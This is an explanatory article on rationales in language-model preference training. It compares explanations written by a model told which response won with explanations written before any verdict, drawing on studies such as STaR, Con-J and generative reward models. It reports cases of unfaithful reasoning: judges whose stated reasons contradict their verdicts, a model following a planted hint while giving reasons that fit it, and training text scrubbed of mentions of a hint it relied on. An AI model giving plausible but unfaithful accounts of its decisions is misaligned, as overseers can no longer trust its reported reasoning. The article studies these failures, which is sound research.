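# Post-hoc rationalization when the explaining model is told which response was preferred

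## Rationales written before and after the preference is known

Developers train language models partly on comparisons, in which a person or another model reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The dataset records the choice but rarely the reasons for it. A common way to fill this gap is to show a language model the prompt and both responses, tell it which response was preferred, and ask it to explain why. The explanation is a post-hoc rationalization because the model writes it to fit a choice it did not make.

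Researchers use these explanations to train other models, and readers may treat them as evidence of what the training rewards. How trustworthy they are depends a good deal on whether the model was told which response was preferred before it wrote them.

### Preference pairs and what models learn from them

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, and the preference label records which response the annotator preferred. Some annotators also rate how much better that response is, but the most common practice is to discard this rating and keep only "chosen" and "rejected", according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

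Developers can use the labels to train a reward model, which is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a single score $r(x,y)$. The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$ as

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

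The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then train the policy, the model that will answer users, to produce responses that score highly.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the policy can play that role itself. DPO compares the policy $\pi_\theta$ with a frozen reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and asks how much more likely each response has become since training began. For each pair it minimizes

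$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\beta$ controls how far the policy may drift from the reference. In words, each update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round.

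Neither formula includes the reason for a preference, so two annotators who pick the same response for opposite reasons produce identical training examples. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) points out that a longer response may win one comparison because it is comprehensive, while a shorter one wins the next because it is concise. Having annotators write down their reasons is expensive, so *EnGRICH* (2026), a method for training judges on human critiques, assumes that only a small fraction of the data has critiques and the rest has only labels.

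### Three ways to get a rationale from a model

A rationale is text that gives reasons why one response is better than the other. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) includes the prompts used to collect rationales, and these prompts differ in only a few lines.

When a model reasons before it decides, it is instructed to act as an impartial judge and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It is also instructed not to favour a response for its position or length. The user's question follows, with the two responses marked A and B. The model must begin with a short explanation and end with its verdict, a single letter in double brackets. This rationale is label-blind, meaning that the model writes it before giving a verdict and without having seen the preference label. Because a language model produces text from left to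 right, the reasons can influence the verdict, though they may not. A model that judges this way is a generative reward model.

When the model is told which response was preferred, the prompt is nearly the same as the one that asks for a verdict. It keeps the instruction to be as objective as possible, but replaces the verdict format with a closing request to explain why response A is better than response B, or the reverse, depending on the label. Just and colleagues make the same request of the model they are about to train, asking for general reasons in one version and as much detail as possible in another. Rationales produced this way may also reveal the label through their wording, which is known as label leakage.

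In the decide-then-filter method, the model gets the reason-then-decide prompt, and the researchers keep its rationale only if its verdict matches the label. Mahan and colleagues take this filter from the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a 2022 method that trains a model on its own chains of reasoning that reach the right answer. The label never appears in the prompt, but it determines which rationales are kept.

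Because there are only two possible verdicts, a judge that guesses will pass the filter about half the time, whatever its rationale says. The filter also leaves examples without a rationale when the model keeps disagreeing with the annotator. In such cases, STaR gives the model the correct answer as a hint and has it reason backwards. A pipeline that does the same mixes rationales written with knowledge of the label into those written without it, and does so on exactly the examples where the model, without the hint, chose the other response.

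Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, use both kinds of rationale in a single pipeline. They sample eight judgments for each pair and sort them by whether the verdict matches the label, because their training method needs both a right and a wrong judgment to contrast. Sometimes all eight are right or all eight are wrong, so they also use hinted sampling, in which the prompt names one response as the better one and the model writes a judgment to match. They do this twice per pair, once with the correct hint and once with the incorrect one, which gives them an argument for each response from the same model.

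### Two good rationales for one pair

Mahan and colleagues give an example showing that a fluent rationale does little to establish which response is better. The prompt is "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." Response A is "Dolphin and shark." Response B is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins."

Two judges compared these responses. Both are versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and both reasoned before deciding, without seeing the label. One had been trained further on its own judgments, which raised its accuracy. This judge wrote that A lacks depth and that B is more detailed. It then noted that the question asks for two species and that B names three, and it chose A. The other judge went through the six criteria in the order the prompt lists them. It also noted that B names more than two animals, but it counted this in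 B's favour, as a more comprehensive answer, and chose B.

Mahan and colleagues treat A as the correct choice, and most readers will probably agree. But the label could be hard to guess from the two rationales alone. Both are orderly, give the other response some credit, and point to features that the responses really have. The rationale for B arguably follows the instructions more closely, since the criteria include depth and level of detail. If the dataset had recorded B as the winner, a model told this could have written much the same rationale for B.

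Knowing which response was preferred does not reveal why. Response A names exactly two animals, but it is also shorter and comes first. An annotator who likes brief answers would also have chosen it, as would one who clicks on the first acceptable answer.

When a model is told which response was preferred, its rationales can contradict each other, which makes the error easier to catch. Just and colleagues print two rationales by the same small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, for a question about organs that secrete hormones. In the general version, the model credits the preferred response for answering directly and faults the other for excessive detail. In the detailed version, it credits the preferred response for its detail and faults the other for not saying which hormones the kidneys secrete. The losing response can hardly be both too detailed and too vague, so at least one rationale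 misdescribes it, though either would look fine alone.

### Faithful, sound and merely plausible

A rationale can be good in at least three ways, and being good in one doesn't guarantee being good in another. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two of them. An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what produced the decision, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right.

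Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human ratings cannot measure an explanation's faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also conclude that the test should not depend on whether the model's answer is correct, since a wrong decision has a faithful explanation too. Label-filtered rationales therefore need a separate test of faithfulness, because a match with the label is evidence that the verdict was right, but not that the stated reasons led to it. Nor does an explanation's usefulness show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the nicer-looking explanations tend to accompany correct answers, yet every explanation would misrepresent the model's reasoning.

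They also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because any readable summary of a model's processing leaves something out. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls measuring faithfulness an open problem because researchers rely on indirect tests whose conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

A rationale is *sound* if its reasons are true of the responses and support the verdict, whether or not they caused it. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar idea into a score. The method splits a rationale into single claims and checks each one against the evidence it cites and the claims it builds on. A conclusion scores no higher than the weakest claim it depends on. The method then checks whether the surviving claims are enough to justify the verdict, and deducts marks for important issues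 that the rationale ignores. The paper proposes this because generative reward models typically learn from whether the verdict matches the label, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also describes. Under that scheme, two judges that are right equally often earn the same reward, no matter how bad one judge's reasons are.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) addresses the same problem by comparing the judge's reasons with reasons that people gave. Sun and colleagues object that a rationale can differ from the human one and still be valid, or resemble it and still rest on unsupported claims. That seems right, but their own method also needs an outside input, a set of weights for the criteria. Suppose that only two things count in the ocean pair, following the instruction (weight $w$) and detail (weight $1-w$), and that A wins completely on the first and B on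 the second. In their scheme the overall comparison is then $w - (1-w) = 2w - 1$, which favours A only if $w$ is above one half. Someone who cared more about detail than about following the instruction could call the rationale for B sound, because soundness always depends on some view of what makes a response good.

Faithfulness and soundness can each occur without the other. If a judge picks B for its length and gives that as its reason, its rationale is faithful but unsound. If a judge picks A because A came first but cites the word "two" in the question, its rationale is sound but unfaithful. Most readers would find the second rationale more plausible.

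### What a rationale might be about

It makes sense to ask whether a label-blind rationale is faithful to the judge's own decision, but a label-told model made no decision. Its rationale has to be about something else, and there are three candidates, which people often confuse.

The direct way to learn an annotator's reasons for a preference is to ask the annotator, which is the purpose of collecting expensive human critiques. When the annotator is a model, as in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset, it is again unclear whether its written reasons are faithful to what determined its preference.

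Another is a regularity in the dataset. In the version of UltraFeedback that Just and colleagues used, chosen responses average 1,305 characters and rejected ones 1,124. In Orca DPO Pairs, another common dataset, chosen responses are shorter, averaging 784 characters to the rejected ones' 978. Such a pattern is found by counting across thousands of pairs, and it can exist without any annotator having had it in mind. A rationale for a single pair can be entirely right about that pair without mentioning it.

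The last candidate is what a trained reward model responds to. The dataset alone does not show this, because training does not simply copy the patterns in the data. Just and colleagues found that a model trained with DPO on Orca, where the shorter response tends to win, wrote answers about as long as those of a model trained on UltraFeedback. That result concerns policies rather than separate reward models, but the same caution applies to both. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, therefore test proposed reasons on the reward model itself. They start with the response that the reward model scores higher, regardless of which one a person might have preferred. If the proposed reason is correct, adding the feature it names to the lower-scoring response should raise that response's score, and removing the feature from the higher-scoring response should lower its score.

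For the ocean pair, one could cut "whales" from B, leaving "Common ocean animals include sharks and dolphins", which names two animals but is still a full sentence. A large jump in B's score would suggest that the number of animals affects the reward model's score. If the score hardly moved, but rose when B became "Sharks, whales, dolphins", brevity would be the more likely explanation. In either case, the annotator may have wanted exactly two animals.

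## The case for telling the explaining model which response won

The simplest argument for telling the explaining model which response won is that someone has already compared the two, and a model that has to guess the result will often be wrong. Ye and colleagues measured this on a dataset of creative writing tasks, such as poems and headlines, for which human annotators had recorded their preferences. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, picked the annotators' choice in 55.6% of pairs and the much smaller Qwen2-7B-Instruct in 53.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

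Filtering out label-blind rationales that disagree with the human label leaves no rationale for pairs on which the model keeps disagreeing with people, and these may be the pairs it most needs to learn from. A model that knows the label can write a rationale for every pair and focus on finding reasons instead of guessing which response won.

Knowing the right verdict should make sound reasons easier to find, and sound rationales may be enough for training even if they aren't faithful.

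### Reasoning backwards from a known answer

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) developed the technique for questions with known answers rather than preferences. They found that repeatedly training a model on its own successful reasoning eventually stopped helping, because questions the model always got wrong never produced training examples.

Zelikman and colleagues' remedy, which they call rationalization, is to put the right answer in the prompt. For example, one question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. In the hinted version, the word "CORRECT" appears next to the option "grocery cart", and the model reasons towards that option. Before training, they delete the hint and keep the reasoning, so that the example looks as if the model had found the answer unaided. They have to do this because the model won't get hints when it is in use.

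A model given only the question $x$ samples its rationale $e$ from $p(e \mid x)$. When the prompt also includes the answer $a$ as a hint, the model samples from $p(e \mid x, a)$. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that this second distribution may be better for finding good reasoning.

"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" tested its method on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, with and without hints that gave the correct answer during training. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, accuracy was 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after training to answer directly. Hinted rationales covered only 8.5% of the training questions, but the share the model solved without a hint also rose, from 69.7% to 78.2%, so the hints seem to have helped with more than the questions they were used on. In a separate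 test on addition, the model without hints had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next, while the model with hints learned several lengths at once.

The benefit was much smaller on GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems. Accuracy rose from 10.1% to 10.7%, and some of that gain may come from the ten extra rounds of training the hinted version received. Hinted rationales covered just 0.5% of the training problems, because GPT-J seldom wrote a solution that reached the answer even when the prompt included it.

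Zelikman and colleagues found that replacing hints with more attempts at each question, sampled with more randomness, made results worse. The extra attempts led to more right answers reached through wrong reasoning, and models trained on those answers did worse than models trained without hints.

These results support the use of hints, but a correct answer constrains the reasoning less for preference pairs than for math problems. A hinted solution to a math problem has to produce a particular number, and the low yield on GSM8K shows that a model can fail at this. A hinted judgment only has to end in the letter A or B, so almost any text can come before it. Zelikman and colleagues warn that decisions between two options produce many poor rationales, and they call filtering out the bad reasoning an open problem.

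In some experiments, they also left hints in part of the training data so that the model would not lose the ability to use them, and they saw it learn to rely on them. One question asked where Billy might have been while he drank coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model reasoned that people can wait for flights at an airport, but concluded that the answer was "train station", the hinted option. The mistake is easy to spot because the reasoning supports a different answer. A more fluent model could copy the hint just as readily and give reasons that fit it.

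### Adding rationales to DPO

Just and colleagues brought label-told rationales into preference training in 2024, with a small change to DPO. They start from the probability that an annotator prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$ and that the rationale for this preference is $e$. By the chain rule of probability, this is

$$P(y_c \succ y_r,\; e \mid x) = P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)\;\, P(e \mid x,\; y_c \succ y_r).$$

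The first factor is the ordinary probability of the preference, which DPO already expresses in terms of the policy. The second is the probability of the rationale given that preference. Just and colleagues replace it with the policy's own probability of writing $e$ when its prompt contains both responses and states which one won. Training should make the whole product as large as possible, which is the same as making its negative logarithm as small as possible. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and for each pair the loss becomes

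$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \;-\; \gamma \log \pi_\theta(e \mid x,\; y_c \succ y_r).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$ is the plain DPO loss for the pair. The last term trains the policy to reproduce the rationale word by word, without a rejected rationale for contrast or a reference model to restrain the policy. $\gamma$ is the weight on this term. The chain rule gives $\gamma = 1$, but Just and colleagues make it adjustable and use 2 in their main experiments. The exact value seems to matter little. When they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with values from 1 to 10, it beat the DPO model in 55% to 62% of comparisons, with no clear trend.

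This loss avoids a common problem with label-told rationales, which is that a model meant to learn to predict the label could instead read it from the rationale. Here the label is already in the prompt when the model learns to write the rationale, so the rationale can't leak it. After training, the policy answers users rather than judging responses, so the rationales can only help by changing the weights that produce those answers.

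However, the chain rule works equally well in the other order, where the probability of the rationale is multiplied by the probability of the preference given the rationale. That version describes a judge that reasons before it decides. The derivation therefore does not show that the label should come first, and experiments are needed to determine which order works better.

### Fewer pairs for the same result

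Just and colleagues trained models on up to 12,000 pairs from each of Orca DPO Pairs and UltraFeedback. Their main model was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which also wrote the rationales it learned from. They repeated parts of the study on other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All of these models are far weaker than current ones. To compare two trained models, they had both answer 512 test prompts and asked GPT-4o which answer was better. They shuffled the order of the answers and averaged over three rounds of judging.

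On Orca, plain DPO levelled off after 9,000 pairs at a win rate of about 60% against a model that had only learned to imitate the chosen responses. With rationales, the model reached the same level after about 3,000 pairs and later exceeded 66%. In a direct comparison, a model trained with rationales on 1,000 pairs already beat a DPO model trained on 11,000, and with more data its win rate passed 60% on both datasets. Since human preferences are expensive and a small model's rationales are nearly free, this is a strong practical argument for the method. Just and colleagues also prove that rationales can reduce the data needed, but only under assumptions about how much the rationale reveals about the label and how little else it contains.

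The explaining model could be different from the one being trained. Rationales from Llama 3 8B and from Phi-3-Mini, a model with about 3 billion parameters, worked almost as well for Mistral as its own. Training progressed faster with general rationales, which name broad qualities such as clarity and directness, than with detailed ones. Just and colleagues think this is because the same broad qualities recur across many pairs. For another model, Zephyr-7B-Beta, only the general rationales helped, and training with the detailed ones tied with DPO.

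Just and colleagues tested whether the content of the rationales matters by corrupting it in two ways. First, they shuffled the detailed rationales so that each pair came with an explanation of some other pair. The model trained on these won less than 1% of comparisons against a model trained on the original rationales and lost 99%. Second, they rewrote the general rationales to mean the opposite. The model trained on these won 10% of comparisons, and the model trained on the originals won 87%.

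Differences this large rule out the idea that any extra text would do. But they may reflect the harm done by bad rationales more than the benefit of good ones. A model trained to produce explanations unrelated to its prompt learns to ignore the prompt, which could ruin its answers to users as well. Neither test covers the error one would most expect from a model that knows the label, which is a rationale that is on topic and supports the right response but gives false or irrelevant reasons. Nor did Just and colleagues compare rationales written with and without knowledge of the label. Their experiments therefore support training on rationales, but don't show that the explaining model needed to know which response won.

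### A judge that asked for short answers

GPT-4o, the judge, had to decide which response was "more helpful, harmless, and concise". The models trained with rationales wrote much shorter answers than the DPO model, with an average output length of 364 versus 2,021 on Orca prompts and 1,299 versus 2,066 on UltraFeedback prompts. Just and colleagues noticed that answers became much shorter when the rationales mentioned conciseness. The model therefore learned from the rationales to be brief, which the judge had instructions to reward.

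It may have been reasonable to infer from Orca that shorter responses are better, since its chosen responses are shorter on average than its rejected ones. If the output lengths are in characters, as the dataset averages are, the Orca model's outputs were much shorter than the chosen responses, which average 784 characters, while on UltraFeedback the outputs were very close to the chosen average of 1,305. The comparison is rough because the test prompts differ from the training prompts, but it suggests that a rationale can turn a mild tendency in the data into a strong rule.

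Concision probably does not fully explain the wins. Just and colleagues found that adding rationales also raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for length, although the average answer lengths of all the models in the DPO comparison were between 1,627 and 1,899. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge that needs no judge, models trained with rationales scored 35.7% against 34.9% without them on the Orca data, and 33.1% against 31.5% on UltraFeedback. These gains are small, but a judge's preference for short answers cannot explain them.

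### Arguing for both responses

Ye and colleagues use the label differently. They want to train a judge rather than a policy, and their method, Con-J (short for a judge trained on contrastive judgments), has the model argue for both sides of each pair.

The two hinted prompts for each pair of answers differ only in which answer is labeled as better. Each prompt shows the required output format with the hinted verdict already filled in. If the model still fails to follow the format, the researchers ask again for the rationale alone and insert it into a template next to the verdict. This gives them one judgment with the right verdict and one with the wrong one. They also get pairs of judgments from the model's unhinted responses whenever these include both right and wrong verdicts.

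Next, the researchers remove the hints, so the training prompt contains only neutral instructions, the question and the two answers. They apply the usual DPO loss to judgments instead of responses, which teaches the model to prefer the judgment with the right verdict. They also add a very small term for imitating the correct judgments.

Ye and colleagues explain why imitation alone is not enough. "Answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2" may be correct for one pair, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped may be correct for another. A model that only imitates such sentences can learn their common wording without learning to tell which answer has the errors. Training on the contrast between correct and incorrect judgments has a further advantage when both were written to hints. Any habits that come from arguing for a given verdict should appear in both judgments, so training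 should do little to favour them.

Ye and colleagues tested Con-J on three datasets of their own, with about 120,000 creative writing pairs, 50,000 math pairs and 50,000 coding pairs. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which each judge's choice matched the human label. All the judges are based on Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

| Judge | Creative writing | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
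| Con-J, imitation only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Con-J without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Con-J with hints | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Reward model that outputs a score | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |

Hints added 11.1 points on creative writing and 7.6 on math. The gain of 1.9 points on code was not statistically significant. Con-J was less accurate than an ordinary reward model on all three datasets without hints, but hints made it clearly better on creative writing and about equal on math and code.

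This is probably the best evidence from 2024 for telling a model the label. It fits the argument about hard pairs because the largest gain came on creative writing, where the untrained judge was close to chance. But the comparison changes two things at once. Without hints, some pairs produced no contrast and dropped out, so the hinted version also had more training data. A supporter of hints would reply that covering those pairs is the reason for using hints.

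### Resistance to bias, and rationales that don't match their verdicts

Writing rationales might keep a judge from learning superficial patterns in its training data, such as a preference for long answers. To test this, Ye and colleagues selected math pairs in which the preferred answer was right and the other was wrong. They then altered some of the training pairs so that a superficial feature also predicted the winner. In one version, GPT-4o rewrote the right answers in everyday language and the wrong ones in formal mathematical language. In the other, GPT-4o restated the right answer's points, and the researchers appended this text to make the answer longer without adding information. An adversarial test set reversed the pattern, so that the wrong answers were the ones in everyday language or with the added text.

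Con-J resisted the bias better than the ordinary reward model did. On the adversarial set, it also did better than a version trained to give verdicts without rationales, once the altered share exceeded 20% for the change of style and 33% for the added length. The two versions were about equally accurate on unaltered test pairs, so the rationales seem to have made the judge more robust but not more accurate in general. Ye and colleagues suggest that learning to write a rationale spreads the influence of a biased label over more text, so less of it falls on the verdict.

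However, the experiment tested rationales from a model that knew the label under favourable conditions. Every preferred answer was correct, so there was always a good reason for the model to find. When an annotator picks a response only because it is longer, there may be no such reason, but the explaining model still has to write a rationale.

Ye and colleagues also examined how the rationales changed during training. They took five versions of the judge, trained on 2,000 to 50,000 pairs of judgments, and had GPT-4o rate each rationale for correctness and for consistency with the judge's verdict. They left out questions on which GPT-4o disagreed with the human label. As the judge became more accurate, its rationales became more correct but less consistent with its verdicts.

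In one of their examples, soldiers have to build a 2,000-metre line in five days and have averaged 350 metres a day for the first three. They need to average 475 metres a day over the last two, as the second answer says. The first answer makes a subtraction error and gets 700. The trained judge chose the second answer, but its rationale described the first as "straightforward and accurate" and never mentioned the error, so a reader would have expected the opposite verdict.

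Ye and colleagues suspect that the verdicts improved faster than the reasons because the preference data supervise only the verdicts. In each training pair, the favoured judgment is the one with the right verdict, whether or not its reasons are good. Hinted judgments should be consistent, since the model wrote each one to support a given verdict. The mismatch therefore probably arose during training. If so, even training on sound rationales would not guarantee that a judge's reasons explain its decisions.

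Still, the untrained judge became more accurate when Ye and colleagues gave it the rationales, and rationales from the more heavily trained versions helped more. But a rationale that makes the stronger judge's choice obvious would help a weaker judge even if its reasons were worthless.

### How newer systems use the label

Later systems still use rationales written by a model that was told the label, though often only to prepare a judge for another kind of training. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) ask a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to justify the recorded preference. They add the label to the end of the justification and train a smaller model to reproduce both from a prompt that doesn't contain the label. About 8,700 examples are enough for this stage. They then train the smaller model further with reinforcement learning, in which it writes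 its own judgments without seeing the label and receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.

Chen and colleagues report that reinforcement learning alone did not bring out the model's full ability to reason about preferences. They also warn that models trained on the justifications often overfit to patterns in them, which limits how well the models generalize.

Their results also allow a rough comparison with judges trained without justifications. These judges started from models that had already learned to reason from 800,000 examples produced by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and went straight to reinforcement learning. Averaged over three benchmarks, the judges trained on justifications scored higher at 7 billion parameters (73.9 against 69.2), lower at 14 billion (77.8 against 79.6) and about the same at 32 billion (81.2 against 81.5). Because the starting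 models differ, this doesn't isolate the effect of the justifications. But it suggests that much of their value lies in teaching a model to reason at length, which a model can also learn from other data, though that took far more examples.

DeepSeek's own judge relies less on hints. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first sample judgments without a hint and keep those that agree with the label, leaving out questions the model always gets right. For some of the remaining questions, the model rarely produces a correct judgment, so they optionally tell it in the prompt which response is best and sample once more. They found that the hinted judgments sometimes took shortcuts in the critique, especially on reasoning tasks, and give this as a reason to add reinforcement learning afterward. The hint is therefore least reliable on some of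 the pairs where the model most needs help.

*MR. Judge* (2025), a method for training judges of responses about images, has a similar but more visible problem. The model that writes the reasoning works from written descriptions of the images, not the images themselves. These descriptions sometimes lack the detail needed to choose, so the researchers add a subtle hint about the correct answer and instruct the model not to mention it. Phrases like "as the hint suggests" appeared anyway, so a second model removes them. This hides the hint from the judge in training, but any reasoning that depended on the hint still does.

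Two systems from 2026 try to keep the benefit of a known answer while limiting such shortcuts, though both use answers to questions rather than preference labels. In *Thomson* (2026), a critic reads the document that contains the answer and guides the model in training, which writes the reasoning. That model must then write its final answer from only the question and its reasoning, so the reasoning must at least lead to an answer. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) puts the correct answer into some of a model's attempts and uses a small judge to compare the reasoning in pairs. It proposes using incorrect answers as a next step, to expose more kinds of faulty reasoning. Ye and colleagues had already used incorrect hints for preferences in 2024.

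Sometimes the explaining model has to know which response won because that result is what it has to explain. He and colleagues want to know why a reward model scored one response above another, so they tell the explaining model which one scored higher. They ask it for possible causes, each specific enough to add or remove with a small edit. They explicitly allow unflattering causes, such as unnecessary length, formatting or a confident tone, and tell the model to explain the preference rather than decide which response is better.

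The hinted prompts of Ye and colleagues offer no such option. The model must judge coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and then explain why the named answer is better. If an annotator chose that answer for its length, a model that follows these instructions will probably write that it has better coverage.

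## The case for reasoning before the verdict

A deployed judge sees two responses without a label and has to work out which is better, whereas a model that is told the label only has to justify it. Researchers who prefer label-blind rationales therefore want a judge to learn from reasoning that did not start from the answer. They still need the label to select or reward the judge's own attempts, but they keep it out of the prompt.

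On this view, even a sound rationale can be poor training for a judge if the model that wrote it was told which response was preferred. In the pair about ocean animals, a model that knows A won can open with the decisive fact that A names exactly two. The trained judge in Mahan and colleagues' example reached that fact only after criticising A. A judge needs practice at this kind of search because it will have to find the decisive fact in a new pair on its own.

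### What filtering does to the text

Filtering also uses the label, so it helps to state exactly how it differs from telling. Let $x$ stand for a prompt with its two responses, $e$ for a rationale, $v$ for the judge's verdict and $\ell$ for the label. A label-filtered rationale is a sample from $p(e \mid x, v=\ell)$, which describes what the judge writes when it happens to agree with the label. By the definition of conditional probability,

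$$p(e \mid x, v=\ell) = \frac{p(e,\, v=\ell \mid x)}{p(v=\ell \mid x)} \;\le\; \frac{p(e \mid x)}{p(v=\ell \mid x)}.$$

Filtering therefore can't introduce a rationale that the judge would never write unaided. If the judge agrees with the label half the time, filtering at most doubles the probability of any particular rationale. When the explaining model is told the label, its rationales come from a different distribution, $q(e \mid x, \ell)$, which has no such limit. They may be text the judge would almost never write from the ordinary prompt. Researchers call training text *on-policy* if the model being trained produced it under the conditions it will face in use, and *off-policy* otherwise.

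Knowing the winner also lets a model argue for it from the first sentence. A judge that learns to write such text without the label has to pick a side before giving any reasons, and then uses its reasons to defend a guess. A label-blind judge can do the same, but nothing in its training text requires it.

### Training one judge in three ways

Mahan and colleagues tested these ideas in October 2024 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They split each training dataset into three parts and trained on a new part in each of three rounds. Three of their judges write a rationale before the verdict but differ in what they learn from.

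STaR-SFT uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training by imitation, on rationales the judge wrote without seeing the label, keeping only those that reached the right verdict. STaR-DPO also uses the wrong attempts, contrasting them with the right ones through the DPO loss, as Con-J does. STaR-Rationalizer trains the judge to imitate rationales written with knowledge of the label. Its training prompt omits the label, so the judge has to learn to produce the rationale and then the verdict from the two responses alone.

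One training dataset was UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 pairs on general tasks. On its held-out pairs, the untrained judge agreed with the label 67.8% of the time by majority vote over 32 judgments. STaR-SFT scored 67.4%, so imitating the filtered rationales did not improve agreement. STaR-DPO reached 73.9%, about as good as an ordinary reward model, and the Rationalizer matched it.

The ranking changed on RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, reasoning and safety comparisons that the judges had not trained on. STaR-DPO scored 81.9%, against 77.8% for the untrained judge. The Rationalizer scored below the untrained judge and got worse with every round. The table gives accuracy in percent after each of the three rounds. Its figures come from an appendix and differ from the headline ones by less than a point. The table also includes a second set of judges that trained on UltraInteract, a dataset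 of math, coding and logic problems.

| Judge | Trained on UltraFeedback: held-out pairs | Trained on UltraFeedback: RewardBench | Trained on UltraInteract: held-out pairs | Trained on UltraInteract: RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR-SFT | 68.6, 67.7, 67.4 | 77.3, 77.6, 77.1 | 75.0, 79.2, 80.1 | 74.2, 74.5, 72.0 |
| STaR-DPO | 71.3, 73.0, 73.6 | 81.3, 81.9, 82.6 | 86.5, 88.4, 90.2 | 78.0, 79.9, 79.2 |
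| STaR-Rationalizer | 73.1, 73.6, 73.2 | 75.8, 71.9, 69.5 | 85.1, 88.6, 90.8 | 68.6, 61.4, 58.2 |

On UltraInteract, the Rationalizer scored slightly higher than STaR-DPO on held-out pairs but 21 points lower on RewardBench, where its accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Anyone who tested only on held-out pairs would have concluded that telling the explaining model the label does no harm.

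Ye and colleagues may have found such large gains from hints because they tested on pairs from the same datasets that the judge trained on, where the Rationalizer also did well.

Mahan and colleagues' results also support reasoning before the verdict in general. Among the judges trained on UltraInteract, the best one that gave a verdict without a rationale scored 70.8% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, while STaR-DPO scored 87.2%. An ordinary reward model did worse than chance. On the other RewardBench categories, STaR-DPO scored 75.0%, below the untrained judge's 78.0%.

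### The off-policy explanation

Mahan and colleagues suspect that rationales written by a model that was told the preferred response are too unlike what the judge would write itself. The judge can learn to reproduce them on familiar kinds of pairs, but on unfamiliar ones it writes something different from anything in its training, and its verdicts get worse. They offer this as a hypothesis and say the result needs further study.

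In another experiment, they trained a judge by imitation as before, but took the first round of rationales from GPT-4, a much stronger model. GPT-4 did not see the labels, and the researchers kept only the rationales whose verdicts matched them. After one round, the judge's accuracy was 62.9% on UltraFeedback and 69.6% on RewardBench, both well below the untrained judge's. Two further rounds on the judge's own rationales raised these scores to 71.7% and 78.3%. Training on another model's rationales can therefore make a judge less accurate even when that model did not see the labels, and further training on its own rationales can repair the damage.

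But two results fit the hypothesis less well. GPT-4's rationales also lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback, where the Rationalizer did well. When the first round's text came from Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model in the judge's own family, RewardBench accuracy started at 77.1%, then fell to 68.8% and 63.4% in the later rounds, when the judge was learning from its own text. Those rounds should have helped if off-policy text were the whole problem.

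The design also allows several other explanations. The Rationalizer and STaR-DPO differ in their loss as well as their rationales, so part of STaR-DPO's advantage may come from learning from mistakes. STaR-SFT has the same loss as the Rationalizer, but the Rationalizer's learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, was 20 times higher. Larger updates can make a model fit its training data more closely and lose more of its general ability, which is the pattern in the table. STaR-SFT's smaller updates could also explain why it barely moved from where it started. The Rationalizer also had more pairs to learn from, since the filter discards roughly a third of them. Finally, the method allows a stronger model to write the label-told rationales, which would change the writer as well as the prompt.

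A cleaner test would hold the writer, the pairs, the loss and the learning rate fixed, and change only whether the explaining model's prompt contains the label. It would also need test pairs from outside the training data.

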